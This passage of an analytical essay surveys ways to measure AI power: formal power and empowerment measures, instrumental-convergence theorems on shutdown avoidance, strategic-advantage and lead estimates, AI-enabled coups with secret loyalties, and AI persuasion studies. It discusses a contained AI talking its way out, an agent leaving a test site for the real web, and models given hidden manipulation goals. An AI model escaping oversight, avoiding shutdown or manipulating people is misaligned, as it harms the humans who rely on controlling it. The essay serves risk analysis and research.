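Universal intelligence averages each agent's performance over the same set of environments, so having more money or better connections doesn't raise an agent's score, which reflects only skill. POWER depends only on position because it assumes perfect play, so a genius and a novice in the same state have the same POWER. Empowerment is similar, because it also takes a maximum over everything the agent might do. Optimization power depends on what actually happened, so it mixes skill and position with luck.

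The sealed system, whose examiners burn its answers, would do extremely well on universal intelligence if its exam skill carried over to unfamiliar environments. The wired system, whose exam marks are like a tired trainee's, would score far lower. On POWER the order reverses. If nothing the sealed system writes can affect the world outside its room, it has only one possible future and scores 1/2, the same as a switched-off machine. The wired system's passwords and military connections put it close to 1, even though it would have little idea how to reach most of the futures open to it.

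The sealed system's low score, though, holds only if no sequence of words would persuade an examiner to open the door. If one exists, a perfect player would write it, and the room's POWER would rise sharply. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem with lotteries. Some strategy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that an ordinary person has the power to win.

Optimization power and empowerment may both miss the wired system's most likely disaster, an enormous accident that it did not steer toward. If the system misreads a decimal point and stops a country's wage payments, it scores close to zero bits of optimization power, because it was trying to pay the wages and nearly any other outcome would have served that goal better. If it never learns what happened to the payments, its effect on them adds nothing to its empowerment.

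In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offer a version of POWER that replaces perfect play with the best strategy the agent knows. Of all these formulas, this one comes closest to measuring power over outcomes, because it depends on both skill and position. Their example amounts to a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to two end states, both easy to find. The right door leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number.

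When rewards are random between 0 and 1, a perfect player's expected reward is 3/4 behind the right door and 2/3 behind the left. An ordinary agent will find only one end state behind the right door, which gives it 1/2, so it has more power behind the left door. Which position is stronger therefore depends on the agent in it. An agent still in the corridor can gain power through skill alone. Its expected reward is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can find the three easy end states, and 5/6 if it can find all five. Skill can add power only where a position has options the agent has not found, so it would not help in a room with one possible future.

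### What researchers can estimate

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn universal intelligence into a practical test. One way to approximate the sum is to generate programs at random, use each as an environment and average the agent's results. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the average automatically gives them more weight, as the measure requires. But most short random programs are nothing like a hospital or a computer network, so we could infer little about any particular danger from a high score.

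POWER is easy to calculate for a small board game. Calculating it for a real AI system would require listing the states of the world and how each action changes them. Measuring optimization power requires less information, but it still needs a baseline and a ranking of the system's preferences, which people may not know.

Of these measures, empowerment has been developed furthest for real language models. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much a model's actual choices affected what it saw later. Their measure reflects skill as well as position because it uses the model's actual choices instead of the best possible ones. They trained a neural network to match each moment with later observations, with and without knowing the model's action. The difference between the network's results in the two cases gives an estimate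 of how much information the action carried about those observations.

On simple puzzles, where the team could also calculate the answer directly, the estimates were close to it. Models did much worse when they had to act without reasoning step by step. In a grid puzzle, their empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The team then tested models such as GPT-4o, now long out of date, on copies of real websites. In three of the four areas, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The exception was shopping, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. With all four areas pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

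In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on risk, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. It logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't.) A monitor might therefore be able to spot when an agent gains access to something important, without needing a list of forbidden actions.

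The method also produced some misleading scores. One model did badly on its tasks on a copy of Reddit but had high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the copy for external websites such as the real Reddit. That score is wrong as a measure of usefulness, but a safety monitor would probably want to know that the model had left. In a customer service test that every model nearly always failed, the smallest model had the highest empowerment because it invented commands and received a variety of error messages. Song and colleagues add that empowerment misses indirect influence through other people's beliefs and decisions. This is a serious gap for risk arguments, since the sealed system's best chance of getting out is to talk to people.

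### Measuring the power people keep

Someone worried about losing control to AI may want to measure human power as well. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that roughly counts the goals a person could achieve:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g if they tried, given their knowledge, their habits and what others are likely to do. With ζ set to 2, unreliable control counts for less. Someone who can secure any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in total is worth 0 bits. A person who faces four equally likely outcomes and can't influence any of them has −2 bits. The upper limit is the logarithm of the number of possible goals.

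Unlike POWER, this measure allows for people's limited rationality, so better information or clearer thinking can raise it. Heitzig and Potham want AI agents to have human power, as measured this way, as their objective. They combine people's scores in a way that discourages an agent from concentrating power among a few people or taking away anyone's last bit of it. In principle, one could apply the same formula to AI systems and track human and AI scores over time, but the result would depend on the list of goals and require an accurate model of how the world responds.

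*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows why the goals matter. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One control panel has seven switches that work perfectly but affect nothing the person cares about. Another lets the person achieve any of the four goals. The useless panel gives 9 bits of empowerment and the useful one about 3.7, so an assistant that tried to maximise its user's empowerment would choose the useless panel.

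They also suggest a check that developers could run on the logs of a working system. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would achieve them by chance. If there are four possible goals, and people achieve theirs 90% of the time when chance would give 25%, then outcomes carry at least 1.4 bits of information about what people wanted, out of a possible 2. A system that reliably did the opposite of what people asked could also score above zero, so the developer must confirm that the success rate is above chance. Someone also has to find out what each person was trying to do, which logs don't always show.

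### Do the theorems predict power-seeking?

Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it is useful for so many goals. The thesis bears on the conduct claim in the risk argument, and they prove a version of it for their simplified worlds. They consider every way to shuffle any given set of rewards among the states. If one choice leads to a copy of all the futures that another leads to, plus some more, then under suitable conditions it is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as the other is. Shutdown leads to a single permanent state, so in most shuffles a perfect player who cares about the long run avoids it.

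"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, since real systems rarely act optimally or see the whole state of the world. Later theorems help with the first problem by covering some imperfect agents, including ones that settle for a good enough result. Philosophers have raised other problems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most shuffles of those numbers would have made it stay on. One can reply that the shuffles represent agents the developers might have ended up with, since nobody knows exactly what values training will produce. This reply works only if the shuffles are about equally likely. Turner and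 colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem therefore gives a reasonable starting guess to someone who knows nothing about how a system was trained, but any evidence about its training should count for more.

Thorstad's Dreamland example is harder to answer. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. On the uniform scale, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, but 99 sheep-counting states have 0.99. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by telling it that Dreamland exists. If a sensible agent would instead see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents prefer.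 A defender of the theorem could count only the differences that a realistic goal might depend on, such as money or territory. That seems sensible, but it requires assumptions about goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few.

Avoiding shutdown is also far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that it will pursue enough power to cause a catastrophe. Money helps with most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the rule of law.

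The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems have similar scruples. Thorstad offers some evidence that they might. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, GPT-4o said no and gave sound moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o could identify the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do given the chance, because Häggström's paperclip machine could also give the right answer.

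Even a perfect player doesn't always choose the route that gives it more power. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three end states, while a more direct route leads to two of those three. The junction has the higher POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3). But for two thirds of the random goals, the best end state is on the direct route, so going through the junction is a detour.

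*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) concludes that the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth in it but may be of limited use for prediction. Without knowing what an agent wants, one can't always tell which of its options would bring more power. Careers in banking and virology, for example, each give a person options that the other doesn't. The thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because its options are easier to compare. The theorems may therefore be least useful for predicting what ordinary systems will do, and most useful for a system already close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

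## Strategic advantage: capability relative to rivals

Strategic advantage is how much better one party would do than another if their aims conflicted. A system has no strategic advantage on its own, however skilled it is, so a full description has to name the rival and the contest. For example, a bank's security software might have a large advantage over amateur thieves and none over a foreign intelligence service.

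These comparisons don't always produce a ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, every move beats one of the others and loses to the third, and the same could be true of three hacking systems. When results are more consistent, they can be put on a single scale with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected share of wins, counting a draw as half, is:

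1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Only the gap between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating leaves the expected win rates unchanged. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work. By the standard formula, Fable 5 should win about 63% of comparisons between the two.

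### Decisive strategic advantage

In the extreme case, an AI project or system has what Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the holder's situation, so technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The definition describes an ability, so a project or system that never used the advantage would still have it. "Other advantages" can include position, such as money, allies or command of an army.

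Bostrom lists six strategic skills that could lead there:

| Skill | What it could bring |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A smarter version of the system |
| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, or permission to act |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, or control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | New weapons and surveillance tools |
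| Economic productivity | Wealth, and the influence it buys |

A system with the first skill, making itself smarter, could use it to develop the others. Developers can test versions of most of these skills, but their strategic value depends on the opponent. Hacking skill, for example, is much less useful against a country that patches its software quickly.

If the danger level L in the risk argument is a decisive strategic advantage, the danger claim needs almost no defence, since anyone who could dominate the world could also cause a catastrophe. But the forecast that AI will reach L becomes much harder to support, because no exam score shows that a system could defeat everyone else. L may also be higher than the argument needs, since a system that couldn't dominate the world might still cause a catastrophe by destroying civilisation and itself in the same attack.

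### Advantage without a change in skill

A fairly modest AI system can succeed if nobody can counter it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, since a fix reveals the flaw it repairs. GLM 5.3 was months behind the best models at hacking, but it could still break into browsers that lacked the fixes. Once a user installs the fix, the same attack fails, even though the model's skill hasn't changed.

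A lead can also shrink while the leader improves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and has consistently found that the best models are closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Both kinds of model became better at hacking over that time. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have more capable tools, but less time to prepare before attackers can download something similar.

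### The moving human baseline

Whether AI has an advantage over people depends on what tools the people have. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls human-level capability a moving target. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. Grace therefore compares advanced AI with people who have the best current AI and other tools. A test that compares a model with unaided experts will overstate its advantage over the people it would face.

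An independent agent might still have an advantage over a person using tools. Some skills may not be available as tools, and an agent can choose every step with the final goal in mind. It can also use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can operate a tool. Grace compares this to mental arithmetic, which may help someone find cheaper groceries but makes little difference to a large financial decision, when it is worth getting out a calculator. The agent's advantage may therefore be greatest when events move quickly and smallest on large, important projects.

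Grace argues that a smaller gap between people and AI systems would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, though this doesn't show that people would stay ahead. The argument relies on people having tools they can trust. If they use copies of a system to check that system, and it has harmful aims, the copies may work against them. A developer that keeps its best model private would also face people whose tools are out of date.

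### How political scientists measure power

Political scientists have faced a similar problem with countries, and one approach is to count resources. The Composite Index of National Capability averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. Because the index uses shares, a country that doubles its steel output while every other country triples theirs will score lower on steel.

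Power can also be measured by outcomes instead of resources, but Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, finds problems with both. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, but few people would say that it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Resources aren't the same as power either, just as a bottle of whisky can't make anyone drunk while it stays on the shelf, and its effect depends on the drinker. Resource figures can also change when nothing else does. When statisticians revised Nigeria's national accounts in 2014, its GDP rose by 89%, but nobody thought that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful.

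A framework from NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, considers a country's ability to convert resources into outcomes, as well as the resources and outcomes themselves. Kitchen doubts that any single total could capture all this, and recommends studying one area of competition at a time. Analysts should then ask what counts as being ahead in that area, because being first is enough in some areas, while the size of the gap matters in others.

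In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by its net resources, which are what remains after it has paid to feed, police and protect its own people. His rough measure is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has 20 million people and the other 200 million, the first scores ten times higher. The measure helps explain why Britain beat China in the First Opium War, even though China's economy was several times larger. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* considers net resources a better measure than GDP or the composite index, which seems either to underestimate the United States or to overestimate China and the Soviet Union.

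The obvious gross measure for AI is computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. A net measure would subtract what is already in use. Suppose one company has a million chips and needs 900,000 of them to serve its customers, while a rival has 300,000 and needs 100,000. The rival has twice as many left for research. In an emergency, though, the first company could free up chips by cutting off its customers, whereas a government can't stop feeding its population. Gross resources may therefore be a better guide to what an AI company could do in a crisis than to what a country could do.

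Measuring an AI's power over outcomes would require testing it against opponents. Kitchen recommends war games and similar exercises to find out how much an advantage matters in practice, partly because decision-makers tend to underestimate an opponent's ability to improvise. An AI developer could similarly test its model against defenders who have their own AI tools. This would be more relevant than an exam and safer than waiting for a real attack, but the usefulness of the result would depend on how realistic the exercise was.

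### What a lead is worth

A lead in months can be converted into a ratio of capabilities. Suppose that two developers improve at the same rate, so that each one's capability doubles every T months, and the follower reaches every level L months after the leader. At any moment the leader is L/T doublings ahead, so:

advantage = 2^(L/T)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
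|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 10 times | 4,096 times |

A three-month lead is small if capability doubles every year but large if it doubles every month. The middle column uses the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons.

"Eight times as capable" only makes sense on a ratio scale. Task length in hours is a ratio scale, so the formula can show that the leader handles tasks 1.8 times as long, but not that it is 1.8 times as powerful. The formula doesn't work for the capability indexes because they aren't ratio scales.

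Measuring the lead in months is much safer, because it depends only on the order of the scores and their dates. Stretching the scale doesn't change the day the leader passed the follower's level.

Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. These figures match the formula if T is 5.5 months, Mozilla's doubling time for closed models. But its doubling time for open models is only 3.9 months, so the two groups aren't improving at the same rate. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, even though closed models would by then handle tasks about four times as long as they can now. Trends this short may well not last, but a ratio that assumes equal growth could be out of date within a year.

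### The gap in late 2026

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. To measure the lag, Raschka finds the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as well as the open model on an index of many tests.

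The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed after the release. An average lag depends less on the date of measurement. Epoch AI finds that open models have been four months behind on its own index since January 2026.

The size of the lead also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open model matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 3.6 months. If hacking ability doubled at the same rate, which nobody has established, this lead would amount to a three- to fourfold difference in ability.

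Open models may also look better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

None of these figures measures one company's lead over its closest rival, which is what matters for a decisive strategic advantage. That lead is small among the top closed developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. These comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that stopped releasing its best models could build a lead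 that no public index would show.

### Can gradual progress give a decisive lead?

Bostrom thought the speed of AI progress would largely determine whether one project could dominate. If a system went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, the leader might finish before its closest rival had started. If the same change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

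Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the second half of this in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A soft takeoff has no sudden jumps, but it can still be very fast by historical standards. The advantage from a lead depends on how much progress fits into it, and Kokotajlo used the Industrial Revolution as a comparison. Suppose that a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have dominated the world then. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

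The conclusion follows only if faster progress leaves leads about as long as they are now. Followers can use AI in their research too, and they may copy the leader more quickly. If L and T both shrink to a tenth of their current length, L/T and the advantage stay the same. But some kinds of catching up, such as building chip factories, may not speed up nearly as much as research does.

The record of open models can't settle whether faster progress helps followers, because the answer depends on which model is the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind the closed models, and the more recent GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. Over roughly that period, the doubling time of time horizons fell from about seven months to 3.6, so the lead shrank from 1.4 doublings to 0.9. This suggests that followers gained from the faster pace.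 But DeepSeek released a better model, R1, only a month after V3, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind. Starting from R1, the lead grew from 0.6 doublings to 0.9.

The leader might also improve faster than its rivals, because it has the best AI to help with its research. If its capability doubled every three months and a rival's every four, it would gain an extra doubling each year. Even a tiny lead would then become large without a sudden jump. This version of Kokotajlo's case seems stronger to me than the historical comparison, but it requires the leader to keep its methods and its best models away from everyone else.

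A large ratio may still not be decisive, because rivals can stop the leader without matching it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not dominate the world. Today a country with a few dozen warheads that it can reliably deliver can deter one with thousands. To overcome that deterrent, an AI developer or its government would need a way to disable the warheads or persuade their owners not to use them. If AI provided one, even a lead of a few months might be enough, since the rival would have no working deterrent during that time.

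### When a few people hold the lead

A small group of people, rather than an AI system or a country, could hold a decisive lead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. They start from the fact that seizing power has always required help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so they can stop a coup by refusing. If AI systems could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

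The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could deploy AI systems openly loyal to one person, for example in the armed forces. Someone could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems appear to serve an institution until they receive a signal. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Only the last of these requires a lead in skill. An army of fairly ordinary military robots could carry out a coup if they all obeyed one general, even if every rival country had robots that were just as good. The general's advantage is over other people in the same country and comes from position, so comparing countries' capabilities would not reveal it.

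For this threat, it would be more useful to track how many people can give orders to powerful systems, how many others would have to cooperate, and how long insiders use a new model before anyone else can. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to the most powerful capabilities among several parties, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and making sure AI refuses to help with coups. Wider access removes an exclusive lead, but releasing a model to everyone could help attackers like the ones in the Firefox test. Sharing it only with courts, legislators and independent auditors avoids much of that problem.

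### Total dominance as the ceiling

Strategic advantage has a maximum, which is winning every contest that matters. Elo ratings can rise indefinitely, but the expected share of wins can't exceed 100%. A player 400 points ahead is expected to get 91% of the wins, one 800 points ahead 99%, and one 1,200 points ahead 99.9%. Once nobody can resist the leader, becoming ten times more skilled doesn't make the leader more dominant.

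A measure of capability relative to rivals can stay informative for longer than most exams, because the contest gets harder as rivals improve. Grace notes that competitive tasks leave plenty of room to beat humans for this reason, although a competitor in a zero-sum contest can't win more than there is to win. If both sides improve equally, neither gains anything. For example, brilliant AI prosecutors might face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, and the verdicts might be much the same as before.

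Because strategic advantage is measured relative to rivals, it is unreliable as a warning. Two armies with equally advanced AI weapons would have no strategic advantage over each other, whether the weapons were primitive or capable of killing everyone. A war between them could be catastrophic even if neither side ever came close to dominating the other.

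## Headroom: how much room is left above human performance

An AI system can far surpass the best humans at a task only if much better performance is possible. Any argument in which AI overpowers people through superior skill therefore assumes that the relevant tasks have a lot of headroom above human level. Grace guesses that they do, but calls it an open question.

### Which tasks have room

Some tasks have little headroom because people already do them almost perfectly. Grace's examples include noughts and crosses, solving a Rubik's cube and extracting energy from fuel. In draughts, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that two perfect players always draw, so no machine can beat a person who makes no mistakes. Headroom can also depend on what counts as better. A machine can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than an expert, but a robot can solve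 one in about a tenth of a second, compared with about three seconds for the fastest people.

In other tasks, people have already captured most of the available value. Grace suggests that today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be. A brilliant designer might improve them faster than any human could, but a perfect fork would still be only about 5% better than today's.

Some tasks are also so hard that extra ability soon adds little. Weather is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than seven days (2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6). In other problems, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A player who moves a thousand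 times faster can finish a stack only about ten discs taller in the same time. For many other problems that seem hard, though, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

Contests usually have a lot of headroom, because more skill stays useful as long as the opponent keeps competing. Tasks also have a lot of headroom when finishing twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time. Grace also expects room wherever people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, people could have predicted that machines would be much faster at arithmetic, since humans can keep only a few digits in their heads. People also reuse mental abilities that suit a different job. Grace, for example, uses intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics. A mind better suited to economics might do much better, unless economies are as chaotic as the weather.

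A fixed list of tasks can miss the headroom that comes from inventing new ways to reach a goal. Candle makers in 1800 may have been close to making the best possible candle, but that didn't limit how well people could eventually light a room. An AI system that can't predict a storm a month ahead could still design better flood defences. Treating today's tasks as the limit resembles the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.

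This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from low ceilings on a few tasks that AI can't get far ahead of people overall. But it doesn't show how much room the new tasks have, or how quickly a system could use it. Electric lighting, for example, took decades of experiments, factory building and wiring, and faster thinking would have shortened only part of that.

### The case for little room

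In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can far surpass human performance, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Speed is one important human weakness, but they think most tasks don't require superhuman speed. Where a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", the error that even the best performer would make because the events are partly random, and they think human performance there is already close to the limit.

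Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple software. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both skills would be very useful to a system trying to gain power. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be.

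### Forecasting: level, but not clearly ahead

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that come fairly close to testing the first prediction. It gives AI bots and professional forecasters some of the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared ones.

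A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the next tournament, which is far too close to 0 to tell which side did better. Only the best bots have caught up, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Humans also took the top four individual places, compared with the top nine in the spring.

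These results are consistent with the prediction, because the bots have matched human forecasters without clearly beating them, but the results would look the same if the bots were on their way to surpassing humans. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it won the match by only 3½ points to 2½, and nobody today would take that as a sign that chess play was near its limit. If human forecasters are near the limit of forecasting, the bots' score should stay around zero over the next few tournaments.

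The second major comparison is less direct. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects to the questions. Its *Not So Fast* gives the example of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends more on climate data than on the kind of judgement needed to forecast a new political crisis.

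Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. The price may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but there is some evidence that people can do better. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters a provisional error score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the comparison did not include AI.

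A system that wanted to take power would also have to predict the effects of its own actions, and AI is less proven at that. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast isn't enough. A forecaster may correctly expect a weak economy if the opposition wins an election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition to win. About a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts told Alexander that it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

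Even a bot that is no more accurate than a person is faster and cheaper. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. A system that could compare ten thousand plans in an afternoon might find a much better one than a human team that had time to compare five.

### Persuasion: a clear lead in text

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' opinions on ten UK policy issues. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat on an unrelated topic.

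| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

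AI's lead came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The best humans were as persuasive as AI under those limits, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability, but the result counts against their view that speed rarely matters.

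AI's lead over humans is smaller in some formats. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2% of its Oxford-style debates against human experts and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. AI's effect on opinion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4.

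Changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interests. In the team's closest test of the latter, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, three times the fundraisers' 7 pence, but both sums are tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily.

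The evidence on larger sums is harder to interpret. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give away if they won. People found an AI adviser's arguments more convincing than a human's, but they pledged about £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Nobody had told the AI to push for a donation, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted to do, so the experiment is weak evidence about an AI system that is trying to change someone's behaviour.

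Opinion surveys can't substitute for measurements of behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but it found no detectable correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

Ethical rules limit how far such experiments can go. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, they found that it could change beliefs and behaviour. They kept the stakes low to avoid causing participants real harm, so the prediction about self-interest remains largely untested, and laboratory studies may never settle it. The broader idea that trained humans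 are near the limit of persuasion now looks wrong, at least for conversations in text.

### Mathematics and diagnosis

Mathematics turned out to have far more room above human performance than forecasters expected. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander cites this forecast as an example of how forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

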